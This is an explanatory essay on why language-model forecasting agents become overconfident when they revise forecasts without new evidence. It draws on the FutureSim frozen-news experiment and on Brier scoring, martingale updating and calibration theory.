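# Overconfidence in language-model forecasters that update without new evidence

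## How forecasting agents revise and are scored

A forecasting agent is a language model that searches for information with tools and reports probabilities for future events. Some of these agents revise their probabilities for the same events over time. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed three months of real news to such agents one day at a time, but one run added no articles after the first day. The agent in that run still kept revising its forecasts, grew increasingly confident, and ended with a lower score than it would have received for making no forecasts.

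Revising is normally a good habit for a forecaster. Goel and colleagues cite a decade of research on human experts in which continual updating was associated with more accurate forecasts. In their own main runs, where news kept arriving, every agent's accuracy rose over the three months. The problem in the exceptional run was revising without new evidence.

### One session and many

In a single session, an agent reads a question, looks for relevant material, reasons about it and reports one or more probabilities. The question comes with background text, a resolution date and resolution criteria, the rules for what counts as a "yes". Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for bots, has published the prompt it uses for its own entries. The model receives the question, a summary of recent news and today's date. Before giving a number, it must write how much time is left until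 the question resolves, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also tells the model to put extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time".

Stronger systems add more steps to the session. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one built by the company Cassi AI. This system first generates sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves material and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models make forecasts from the filtered material, and another model analyzes their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

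Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, give a general description that covers all of these designs. The agent starts in a state s₀ = (q, Iₜ), where q is the question and Iₜ is the information set, meaning everything available before the decision time t. At step k it takes an action aₖ, such as a search, and gets back an observation oₖ. An update rule u then produces the next state:

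sₖ₊₁ = u(sₖ, aₖ, oₖ)

When the agent stops, a readout function turns its last state into a forecast. In the simplest case, a model answers directly from its prompt, so there is one step and the only action is answering. This description does not require observations to be informative. A search may return an article the agent has already used, and opening a notes file returns the agent's own words, but both enter the state the same way a new report does.

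In FutureSim, each simulated day begins with a file listing every question, the agent's current forecast and the date it made that forecast. The agent can search the news archive, read and write notes, submit new probabilities for any open question, and then move the calendar forward one day. The model runs in a harness, which is software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and schedule. The harness that Goel and colleagues wrote clears the model's context after every session. The agent's earlier reasoning is then kept only in its notes and stored probabilities, so much of what it reads on day 40 is text it wrote on earlier days.

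The agent decides whether to revise a forecast and is never required to. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the calendar, so the researchers added prompting to encourage updates. An agent can err by leaving a forecast stale or by revising it needlessly, and prompting meant to prevent the first error may encourage the second.

### What counts as new evidence

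Information is new evidence on a question if the forecaster did not have it when making the last forecast and it is more likely to turn up if one answer is true than if another is. An update without new evidence is a revision made when the forecaster has learned no such information since the last forecast.

One FutureSim question was who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. A new article reporting that a large party had picked its candidate would be evidence, and so would the resolution of a related question, such as which party won the most seats. If candidates had to register by a certain date, the passing of that date would also be evidence, because it would rule out anyone who had not registered. Rereading last week's article about the front-runner would not be evidence, because the forecast already reflects it. Rereading the agent's own rationale would not be evidence either.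 Even if the agent described the case for one candidate as strong, its rationale adds no support beyond the articles it was based on.

An old article can justify a revision if the agent is reading it for the first time. An agent that gets no new articles can therefore still gain evidence if its archive is large and mostly unread. A second outlet's version of a wire story the agent has already read adds very little. An agent that finds an arithmetic error in its earlier reasoning should correct its forecast, even though it has learned nothing new about the world.

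Silence can be evidence as well. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that two companies will announce a merger within 90 days, and thinks that an announcement, if one comes, is equally likely on any of those days. After 60 quiet days, two thirds of the ways for it to happen have gone. The remaining chance of an announcement is 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.10, set against the original 0.70 for no merger, so the probability should now be

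0.10 / (0.10 + 0.70) = 12.5%

After 80 days without the event, the probability should be about 4.5%. A forecaster who still says 30% has ignored that evidence, even though no article on the subject has appeared. This is presumably why Metaculus makes its bots write down the time left.

The calculation assumes that the forecaster would have heard about an announcement. If the news archive stopped on day 0, a search on day 60 will find no merger announcement whether or not the companies made one, so the probability should stay at 30%. An agent that didn't realize the archive had stopped would cut the probability of a merger to 12.5% and raise "no merger" from 70% to 87.5%. It would appear to be adjusting carefully for the time that had passed, but its extra confidence would have no basis.

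### Scores and confidence

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. *Hindcast* (2026), a benchmark that replays prediction markets, gives the version for yes/no questions as (p − y)², where p is the probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Always answering 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens, a useful reference point that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, use to put other scores in perspective. With more than two possible outcomes, the common form adds up the squared errors over all of them, which makes the worst possible score 2. (FutureSim reports a skill score derived from this form, in which higher is better and making no forecast earns 0.)

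The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually holds rather than exaggerated ones.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. *Overconfidence* is giving outcomes higher probabilities than the rate at which they occur. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of questions on which the outcome given the highest probability was right, regardless of how high that probability was.

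Forecasters can be equally accurate but very differently calibrated. Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 yes/no questions, favor the same answer as one another on each, and are right on 70. Each forecaster assigns one fixed probability to all of their favored answers.

| Probability given to the favored answer | Top-1 accuracy | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 70% | 0.2325 |
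| 70% | 70% | 0.2100 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.2725 |

The forecaster at 70% is calibrated and scores best. The one at 95% does worse than somebody who answers 50% to everything, despite picking the right answer on 70 questions out of 100. In this simple setting, with accuracy a and stated probability p, the average score is

a(1 − a) + (p − a)²

The first term depends only on accuracy, while the second penalizes miscalibration and grows with the square of the gap between stated probability and accuracy. At 70% accuracy, the total exceeds 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, once the stated probability goes above 90%. An agent that drifts from 70% to 95% on the same favored answers therefore scores worse than a constant 50% forecast. Its top-1 accuracy stays the same, so tracking accuracy alone would miss the decline.

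GPT 5.5, the OpenAI model that did best in FutureSim, had a top-1 accuracy of about 25% on questions where it had to think of the possible answers itself. Among its wrong final forecasts, 27.4% gave the top answer a probability of at least 0.5, and 9.1% gave it at least 0.75. Goel and colleagues take this as significant overconfidence. The figures leave out the correct forecasts, though, and even a calibrated forecaster is wrong on up to a quarter of the answers to which it gives 0.75 or more. A rough count still makes their reading plausible. On 330 questions, 9.1% of the errors is about 23 forecasts, so a calibrated model would also need at least 68 or so correct forecasts at that level. That is possible, but only if GPT 5.5 gave 0.75 or more to most of the roughly 82 answers it got right.

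### How well language models forecast now

On ordinary questions, the best systems now forecast about as well as the best people, so the failure in the frozen-news run does not show that language models forecast badly in general. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They projected that models would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems, led by Cassi AI's, from superforecasters.

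Good Judgment, the company that employs professional Superforecasters, objects in its reply *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares improving machines with a human baseline frozen in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and says that the extrapolation linking the two becomes less reliable over time.

Metaculus tests its bots against people who are forecasting at the same time, which avoids the difficulty. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. A small gap on a limited set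 of questions doesn't prove that the bots are as good as the professionals, but together with the ForecastBench results it makes a large human advantage on such questions unlikely.

These results mostly come from specialized systems. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. Alexander also notes that when researchers tested conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") about a year earlier, the models of the time did significantly worse on them. In August, agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. But de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the companies building these agents, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they still have flaws, including being "sometimes too confident in their reasoning."

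Markets are harder to beat than people. ForecastBench gives entrants in its tournament the current market price for some of its questions, so an entrant can match the price just by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 entrants had done worse than the price by 11 August 2026, and that none had beaten it once the analysis allowed for the number of entrants tested. The superforecasters' median forecast had not beaten it either. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models with the betting market over 104 matches, and the market was just ahead of the best agent, with a Brier score of 0.469 against 0.471. The agents' probabilities mostly stayed close to the market's, so they seem to have recovered the market's information and added little. In FutureSim, GPT 5.5 was ahead of the prediction market Polymarket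 on a few questions, including the winner of the Super Bowl, and well behind it on others, such as a British parliamentary by-election.

ForecastBench, the source of the parity claim, also requires much less revision than FutureSim. By Goel and colleagues' count, the longest run in the original ForecastBench paper consisted of a single action, while an agent in FutureSim may take about 4,000 over the three months. A system can match superforecasters on ForecastBench without having to decide whether to revise an earlier forecast.

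## Why empty updates should change nothing, and how they make the score negative

A rational forecaster's expected next belief equals its present belief. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, write it as

E[Δb | b = p] = 0, for every p between 0 and 1

where b is the current probability and Δb is the change at the next update. The forecast may well move tomorrow, but nobody can tell from today's forecast which way it will move on average. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, give the reason: a rational agent that expected its estimate to rise would already have raised it.

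*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates the property with two fair coins. An observer who wants to know whether both will land heads starts at 25%. After the first toss, she moves to 50% if it lands heads and to 0% if it lands tails. Both moves are large, but the two possible new forecasts still average 25%.

Upward and downward moves don't have to be equally common. In another of their examples, a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe before polling day. An observer becomes slightly more confident of his victory after each quiet day and loses all confidence if he makes a gaffe. Nearly all her revisions are upward, and the small chance of a large drop balances them.

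When there is no evidence at all, the rule is stricter. Bayes' rule in its odds form is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the new information if the answer is yes, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is no. If the information is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change. This is stricter than the martingale property, which only requires changes to average zero, because each change must be zero.

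Bayes' rule describes a reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows. A language model may still find mistakes by rethinking the same evidence, but the martingale property limits which corrections this can justify. If rethinking reliably raised the probability of the leading answer, the model could predict the increase and should make the whole adjustment at once. Rethinking can therefore justify scattered corrections in both directions, but not a rise that continues day after day.

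### Counting the prior twice

Augenblick and Rabin describe faulty updating with a modified version of Bayes' rule:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Correct updating has α = β = 1. A forecaster with β above 1 overreacts to evidence. One with α above 1 gives too much weight to what it already believed, which Augenblick and Rabin treat as a form of confirmation bias. For any number of outcomes, the new probabilities are proportional to prior^α × likelihood^β. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) calls this the exponential updating rule, and *An Information-Theoretic Foundation for the Weighted Updating Model* (2016) extends it to weights that change over time.

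Without evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1, and 1 raised to any power β is still 1. So in this model, a tendency to overreact to evidence can't move a forecast when no evidence has arrived, and only α can. With α = 2, the forecaster counts its prior twice, as if a second, independent source had reported the same odds. A forecast of 60% has odds of 3 to 2. Squaring them gives 9 to 4, or 69%, and squaring again gives 84%.

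*Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* notes that some statisticians recommend departing from Bayes' rule by setting β below 1, because discounting the evidence protects against a badly specified model. That argument does not support setting α above 1.

Small errors of this kind compound. After n empty updates, the forecaster has raised its original odds to the power k = αⁿ. An agent that overweights its prior by only 2% at each update (α = 1.02) reaches k = 5.9 after 90 updates, although no single step would look like a mistake. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the original probabilities, the reported ones are now

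pᵢ = πᵢᵏ / (π₁ᵏ + π₂ᵏ + …)

This sharpening always raises the leading answer's probability and never changes the ranking. Answers that start equally likely stay equally likely. Augenblick and Rabin observe that such a forecaster drifts toward whatever currently seems likely, even when the signals are very weak. In their model, which starts at 50% and has equally strong signals, the first signal fixes the direction of every later move if α is above 2.

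The power formula is a simplification, and a language model's forecasts may not drift along this exact curve. But the formula lets us calculate how much double-counting alone would worsen a score.

### The zero point of FutureSim's score

An agent in FutureSim names up to five possible outcomes for each question and gives them probabilities that may total less than 1. Goel and colleagues score the forecast as

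score = 1 − Σ (p(o) − y(o))²

where p(o) is the probability given to outcome o, and y(o) is 1 for the true outcome and 0 for any other. The sum covers every outcome the agent named, plus the true one if the agent left it out. Full confidence in the right answer earns 1. Full confidence in a wrong answer earns −1, because the agent pays once for the wrong answer and once for the missing right one.

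An empty report has only one term in the sum, (0 − 1)² = 1, so its score is 0. This makes the measure a skill score, a kind of score that meteorologists developed to compare a forecaster with a simple reference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give the general form as

1 − (forecaster's Brier score) / (reference's Brier score)

When abstention is the reference, the denominator is 1, which gives FutureSim's formula. The agents' prompt included this formula and the information that abstaining earned 0 and that a negative score was worse than abstaining.

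Multiplying out the squares gives a more convenient form:

score = 2 × p(true outcome) − Σ p(o)²

The second term depends only on the forecast, and it grows as the forecast becomes more concentrated. Goel and colleagues give two hypothetical forecasts for a Super Bowl that the Seattle Seahawks won. One gives the Seahawks 0.55, the Chiefs 0.25 and the 49ers 0.10, and scores 0.725. The other gives the Chiefs 0.55, the Bills 0.20, the Seahawks 0.15 and the 49ers 0.10, and scores −0.075. The sum of squares is 0.375 in both cases, so the scores differ only because the probability on the Seahawks contributes 1.10 to the first and 0.30 to the second.

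Before the outcome is known, the expected score is

Σ 2π(o)p(o) − Σ p(o)² = Σ π(o)² − Σ (p(o) − π(o))²

where π(o) is the true probability of outcome o. In geometric terms, this is the squared length of the true probabilities minus the squared distance between them and the report. The distance is zero only when p = π, so the score is proper. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities expects Σ π(o)², which can't be negative. The expected score falls below zero only when the report is further from the truth than an empty report would be.

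Each outcome the agent names adds p(2π − p) to the expected score, where p is the stated probability and π is the true one. If the agent names only one answer, that term is the whole expected score. It is highest at p = π, falls to zero at p = 2π, and is negative when the stated probability is more than twice the true one. For an answer with a true chance of 25%, stating 0.25 scores 0.06 on average, 0.50 scores zero and 0.75 scores −0.19.

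An answer loses points on average only if its stated probability is more than twice its true chance of being right, so an answer with a true chance of 50% or more cannot lose points on average. Negative averages come from questions whose leading answer is probably wrong, and FutureSim has many of these. An agent with GPT 5.5's accuracy of about 25% would average 2 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.5 if it put all its probability on its top answer to each question.

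### What sharpening costs

Suppose a question has four possible answers with true chances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A forecaster starts with exactly these probabilities and then sharpens them by a power k. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Power k | Probability on the top answer | Score the forecaster would expect | True expected score | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 40% |
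| 2 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 40% |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 40% |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.78 | −0.01 | 40% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 40% |

Squaring the probabilities lowers the score by only 0.03, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the truth. At k = 6, the top answer has passed twice its true probability and is losing points, but the second answer, at 0.15 against a true chance of 0.3, still adds enough to keep the total positive. If the drift continues to k = 7, the entire score is lost.

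The third column gives the expected score calculated from the forecaster's own sharpened probabilities. It rises to 1 as the true expected score falls. Even a proper scoring rule can't stop a forecaster's probabilities from drifting, because a forecaster that relies only on those probabilities will expect each empty update to improve its score. Actual outcomes could correct the drift, but they are available only when questions resolve.

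Some sharpening would improve the score if the original probabilities were too cautious, but if they were already overconfident, it would take less sharpening to bring the score down to zero. For example, an agent whose first forecasts correspond to k = 2 in the table would reach k = 7 by sharpening them by a further power of only 3.5.

For yes/no questions, a standard breakdown of the Brier score shows where the loss occurs. Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use, is

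Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen often from events that happen rarely. Sharpening every forecast by the same power gives all forecasts with the same probability the same new one, so every 60% forecast becomes a 69% forecast. The forecasts stay in the same groups, so resolution doesn't change, and the whole change in the score comes from calibration error. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a second paper by the same two researchers, stresses that calibration and resolution are independent, so a forecaster can be overconfident and still be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

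### Other reference forecasts

A score of zero means something different on other benchmarks, even some that use the same name for the score. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduces a benchmark built on the prediction market Kalshi and also reports a "Brier skill score", but there zero is the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate, the share of questions that resolved "yes". If that share is r, this forecaster's Brier score is r(1 − r).

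*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) also compares models with the base rate. It uses the base rate instead of a constant 50% because "yes" and "no" are not equally common on Polymarket, the source of its questions. This base rate is a fairly demanding reference because it is calculated from the outcomes of the test questions, which no forecaster could have known in advance. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov) uses the market price as its reference and reports the difference between the agent's and the market's Brier scores instead of their ratio. An agent that copies the price gets exactly zero.

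The choice of reference can change the sign. Li and colleagues asked models about resolved markets without letting them search for information. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, had a Brier score of 0.234, which beats a constant 50% but loses to the base rate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a similar reversal at a much higher level of skill. On one set of market questions, the best language-model forecaster in the original ForecastBench study scored 0.109, while the market price, which was in that model's prompt, scored 0.096. The AIA system, which also saw the price, scored 0.075. Converting these figures with the general formula gives:

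| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against always 50% | Skill against a stricter reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | +0.06 | −0.08 (base rate, 0.216) |
| Best model in the original ForecastBench study | 0.109 | +0.56 | −0.14 (market price, 0.096) |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.075 | +0.70 | +0.22 (market price, 0.096) |

On a single set of yes/no questions, a forecaster who gives full yes/no probabilities and scores below abstention must score below a constant 50% forecast, which earns +0.5 on FutureSim's scale. The forecaster must also score below the base rate, because the base rate never scores worse than 50% on the questions it was calculated from. But a forecaster can score below the market, or even below a constant 50%, and still score far above abstention.

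A negative score against one reference on one set of questions doesn't show how a forecaster would score against a different reference on another set. FutureSim's questions have no fixed list of answers, so a constant 50% isn't an available forecast and there is no single base rate to use. A negative score there means that the agent would have done better to submit nothing, not that it would do worse than a constant 50% forecast on yes/no questions.

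### Testing the path of a forecast

A score can show overconfidence only after questions resolve, but Augenblick and Rabin developed a test that needs only the sequence of forecasts. They measure the uncertainty of a belief b as b(1 − b), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

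The proof takes one line. If the belief goes from b to b′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(2b − 1)(b − b′)

The first factor is already known when the update happens, and the second averages zero by the martingale property, so their product averages zero. In the two-coin example, total movement is 1/16 if the first toss is tails and 5/16 if it is heads. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 and confirms the result.

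Evidence makes a rational forecaster more certain on average, so rising confidence is not in itself a sign of error. It becomes suspicious when the forecast moves too little relative to the fall in uncertainty. A forecast that drifts from 70% to 95% in five equal steps has a movement of only 0.0125, but its uncertainty falls by 0.1625. People seem to err in the opposite direction. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty would justify.

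A single path of small steps, however, can't show that a forecaster is irrational. Suppose the politician in the earlier example has an even chance of getting through the campaign without a gaffe. If he does, a rational observer climbs from 50% to 100% in small daily steps, and with enough days her total movement is close to zero. Augenblick and Rabin show that too much movement can expose a single path as irrational, but too little can't. A rational path that starts at 50% and ends in certainty has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. From one path, the test can therefore detect excessive swings back and forth, but not the steady climb that double-counting produces.

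Researchers need many paths to detect that climb. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes the standard procedure of calculating movement minus uncertainty reduction for each path and testing whether the average differs from zero. One FutureSim run would provide a large sample of forecasts, but they share an agent and a news archive, so they carry less information than the same number of independent paths.

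Even with many paths, the test is poorly suited to this error:

- It misses any change that starts from exactly 50%, because the factor (2b − 1) is then zero.
- It responds weakly to overweighted priors. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a rational forecaster has a ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction of 1. Setting α to 1.25 lowered the ratio only to 0.90, while the opposite error, α = 0.75, raised it to 2.44.
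- The result can change sign if the path includes the final outcome. In the drift from 70% to 95%, suppose 70% was correct. The forecaster is then wrong 30% of the time and has to fall from 95% to zero. Average movement over the whole path becomes 0.285, more than the initial uncertainty of 0.21, so too little movement has turned into too much.

Language models may also give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. This noise adds movement without reducing uncertainty. It also distorts He and colleagues' Martingale Score, the slope of a regression of belief changes on prior beliefs. A positive slope indicates *belief entrenchment*, a tendency to update further in the direction the forecaster already leaned. An error that makes the measured prior too high also makes the next change look too low, which pushes the slope down. Akke and colleagues show that this can make a perfectly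 rational agent appear to overreact to new data, and they correct for it. Uncorrected noise would also make an entrenched agent look less entrenched than it is.

An experimenter who controls the information can avoid most of these difficulties. Augenblick and Rabin point out that if the correct sequence of beliefs is known, any departure from it is an error. With no new evidence, the correct sequence is constant, and repeated runs can separate steady drift from noise. FutureSim's frozen archive nearly meets this condition, but the agent could still find old articles it had not yet read.

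## A replay of three months of news, with the news cut off

### The questions and the archive

FutureSim starts on December 24, 2025, with 330 open questions, and ends when the last of them resolves on March 28, 2026. Goel and colleagues chose a period after the models' training data ended, so the agents had to forecast the events rather than recall them.

A language model wrote the questions from Al Jazeera articles published during those months. Each question asks for a short answer that the article contains, such as a name or a country, and is worded as if the event had not yet happened. The researchers began with more than 10,000 articles and ended with 330 questions. They removed questions that models could answer confidently from material available by June 2025. They also removed questions that models still got wrong in April 2026 with full web access, because the recorded answer might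 be wrong. Finally, they moved each resolution date back to the first day that public evidence revealed the answer. One discarded question asked which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States in April 2026 over measles. Public evidence already pointed strongly to Mexico in November 2025.

About three quarters of the questions concern international politics, armed conflict or sports, and most are hard. The researchers ran the four best models in their own harness. On 229 questions, none of the four ended with the right leading answer, and on 33 all four did.

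The agents' only source of news is an archive of 7.36 million articles from 141 outlets. An agent can search only articles dated up to the current simulated day. About 244,000 articles, or 3%, arrive during the simulation. The researchers built this closed archive after a commercial search service revealed later events to an agent. On the simulated date of January 30, the agent searched for favorites in the Olympic women's downhill, and the service returned a page dated January 9 that already listed the medalists of the February race.

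Goel and colleagues show a forecast that GPT 5.5 submitted on Nepal's next prime minister. It gave Balendra Shah a probability of 0.34, gave four other people 0.18, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, and left 0.23 unassigned. Shah took office, so the forecast earns 2 × 0.34 − 0.17 = 0.51 under the formula in the previous section. When a question resolves, the agent sees the correct answer and its own score.

The agents are told to maximize a time-weighted score, which for each question is the average of the daily scores over all the days the question was open. A good forecast therefore raises the score more if the agent makes it early. The weighting gives an agent no reason to exaggerate, because each daily score is proper.

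For each simulated day, Goel and colleagues score the forecasts the agent held that day against answers that became known later, so the agent could not have seen these scores at the time. A curve in their charts can therefore move only when the agent changes a forecast or makes a new one, and the first point shows what the agent would have scored if it had never revised anything.

### Five agents with daily news

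The main experiment tested five models, each in an existing coding harness. GPT 5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus ran in the open-source OpenCode, and Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT 5.5 had the highest accuracy and skill score. Its leading answer was right on 24.8% of the 330 questions, or about 82. Opus 4.6 started lower but improved considerably as news arrived, and DeepSeek V4 Pro narrowed its gap to GLM 5.1.

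Many of the agents had negative skill scores, which means they did worse than an empty forecast, the constant prediction that scores zero. In the abstract of the version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Goel and colleagues describe these agents as having "worse calibration than a constant predictor".

Calibration is the right thing to blame for a negative average. Let A be the average probability an agent gave to the true answer, and B the average sum of its squared probabilities, so that its average score is 2A − B. If the agent had multiplied every probability by the same factor λ, it would have scored

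2λA − λ²B

The scaled score is highest at λ = A/B, where it equals A²/B, which can't be negative. If the original score was below zero, then B was more than 2A, and the best factor is less than one half. So an agent with a negative average could have scored above zero with the same answers in the same order by multiplying all its probabilities by this factor, provided it gave some probability to at least one true answer.

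Qwen3.6 Plus was the agent that most clearly got worse. Its skill score fell over the three months even though news arrived every day and its accuracy rose. Goel and colleagues describe it as "overconfidently reinforcing its existing predictions". An agent that is right more often but scores worse is probably putting too much probability on its wrong answers, which fits their description.

But Qwen's decline could have two other explanations. Because news was arriving, Qwen could have overreacted to weak but real evidence. It was also the only agent that didn't forecast every question. A question without a forecast counts as zero, so an overconfident first forecast on a question it had skipped would lower the average without any revision.

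GPT 5.5 was overconfident with daily news too. The earlier figure of 27.4%, for wrong final answers with a probability of at least 0.5, comes from the daily-news run, not the frozen-news run.

A smaller experiment used three copies of an older model, DeepSeek V3.2. When the copies ran alone with access to the same news, their forecasts moved further apart over time. When they could see the average of one another's forecasts, their forecasts moved toward it. The copies that ran alone may have drifted apart because they read different articles or because each built on its own earlier forecasts.

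### The frozen-news run

In the frozen-news run, GPT 5.5 got the same questions and calendar, but the researchers added no articles after the first day. On the last day, its leading answer was right on 17.9% of questions, or about 59, compared with 82 when news kept arriving. The gap of 23 questions is about twice the standard error for two independent samples of this size. Both runs used the same questions, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise, but it would not account for variation between repeated runs.

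Any forecaster would probably lose accuracy without news, but the agent could have avoided the fall in its skill score by keeping its first forecasts. With the news frozen, its score ends well below the score with daily news, and below zero. Goel and colleagues call the negative score "eventual", so the agent did not start below zero. They attribute the decline to updates that kept reinforcing the agent's confidence without new evidence. They plot the score but do not give a number for its final value.

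The agent's average score could fall below zero without the agent being nearly certain of its answers. Suppose it had named one answer to each question and always given it the same probability. At 17.9% accuracy, its accuracy without news, its average score would fall below zero once that probability passed 36%. At 24.8%, its accuracy with news, the threshold would be about 50%. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because GPT 5.5 could name several answers and vary its probabilities, but they show that an agent without news has to be less confident to keep its score above zero.

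For the same reason, the gap between the two final scores doesn't prove that confidence grew in the frozen-news run. An agent that missed three months of news would score worse than an equally confident agent that had seen it. The better comparison is between the frozen-news agent's final forecasts and its first ones, which covered the same questions and came before any revisions. The agent's score started at zero or above and ended below zero, so its revisions must have lowered it.

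One gap in this comparison is that GPT 5.5 may not have forecast every question on the first day, though it eventually forecast them all. Any first forecasts it made later would also have moved the curve.

The curve also understates how much the forecasts on unresolved questions worsened, because each question's score is fixed when the question resolves. Of the 330 scores, 122 were fixed by the end of January and 214 by the end of February. Only the remaining 116 questions could change the average in March, so a drop of 0.10 in the overall score that month would require an average drop of 0.28 on those questions.

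The researchers could use their existing records to test whether repeated updates cause the damage. If so, questions that resolved in March should have lost more, relative to their first-day forecasts, than questions that resolved in January, because the agent had more chances to revise them. If the loss was about the same for both groups, it probably happened early, perhaps in a single round of bad revisions.

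### Starting badly, failing to revise and growing too confident

An agent can end with a negative score because its first forecasts were poor, because it failed to correct them, or because it became more confident than the evidence justified. The frozen-news run is an example of unjustified confidence, since GPT 5.5 started with a non-negative score. Another FutureSim experiment shows how an agent can end with a negative score without becoming more confident.

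In that experiment, Goel and colleagues started every agent from the first forecasts Qwen3.6 Plus had made. These were the worst of any agent's and scored below zero, which left the most room for improvement. The news then arrived daily as usual. GPT 5.5, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen barely improved. None of the five reached zero, although GPT 5.5 and several others had positive scores when they started from their own forecasts.

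As questions resolved, each agent saw that its forecasts were earning negative scores. An agent that responded by cutting all its remaining probabilities by more than half would probably have gained points on later questions. The researchers interpret the result as anchoring, meaning that the agents stayed too close to the forecasts they had inherited. The final scores somewhat exaggerate this failure, because agents could not recover the points they lost before they had seen much feedback.

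The agents also left many forecasts alone. All five models revised their forecasts at least once on only 46 of the 330 questions. Accuracy and skill score rose quickly on those 46, probably because strong evidence had prompted the revisions. On each of the other 284, at least one model kept the poor forecast it had inherited.

| Experiment | First forecasts | News | What happened to the skill score |
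|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 with a frozen archive | Zero or above | None after the first day | Fell below zero |
| Qwen3.6 Plus in the main experiment | Below zero | Daily | Fell further |
| Five models starting from Qwen's forecasts | Below zero | Daily | Rose, but stayed below zero |

Qwen appears in two of these experiments. Its score fell in OpenCode but rose slightly in the researchers' own harness, where agents had instructions to change a forecast only if they found specific new evidence. Those instructions may have kept Qwen from making unsupported changes, but the harness also differed in several other ways.

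Anchoring and growing confidence both give an existing forecast more weight than it deserves, even though an anchored agent revises too little and the frozen-news agent revised when it had no reason to. In the shared-start experiment, good evidence against the forecast changed it too little. In the frozen-news run, if the researchers' explanation is right, the agent grew more confident in its forecasts with no evidence for them.

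### Other explanations for the frozen-news result

The curve is evidence that the agent's changes lowered its score. It is weaker evidence that the agent became more confident in answers it already favored, because the score would also fall if the agent moved probability from right answers to wrong ones. The average sum of squared probabilities on each day would help distinguish these explanations. If that sum rose while the agent's leading answers stayed the same, the agent was becoming more confident in them. The published curves show only accuracy and skill score.

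The agent also had some new evidence, because it saw the answers to questions as they resolved. Some of these answers would have helped with other questions. For example, a semifinal result narrows down who can win the final. This information should have raised the score, so the decline is harder to excuse. The agent also received feedback on its own scores, which should have made it more cautious if it was overconfident.

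The archive still held about 7.1 million articles, so the agent may have made some of its later revisions because it found old articles it hadn't seen before. If the agent used them properly, those articles should have improved its forecasts on average. But an agent that searched mainly for articles that supported its leading answer could have grown overconfident even without counting its earlier forecast twice.

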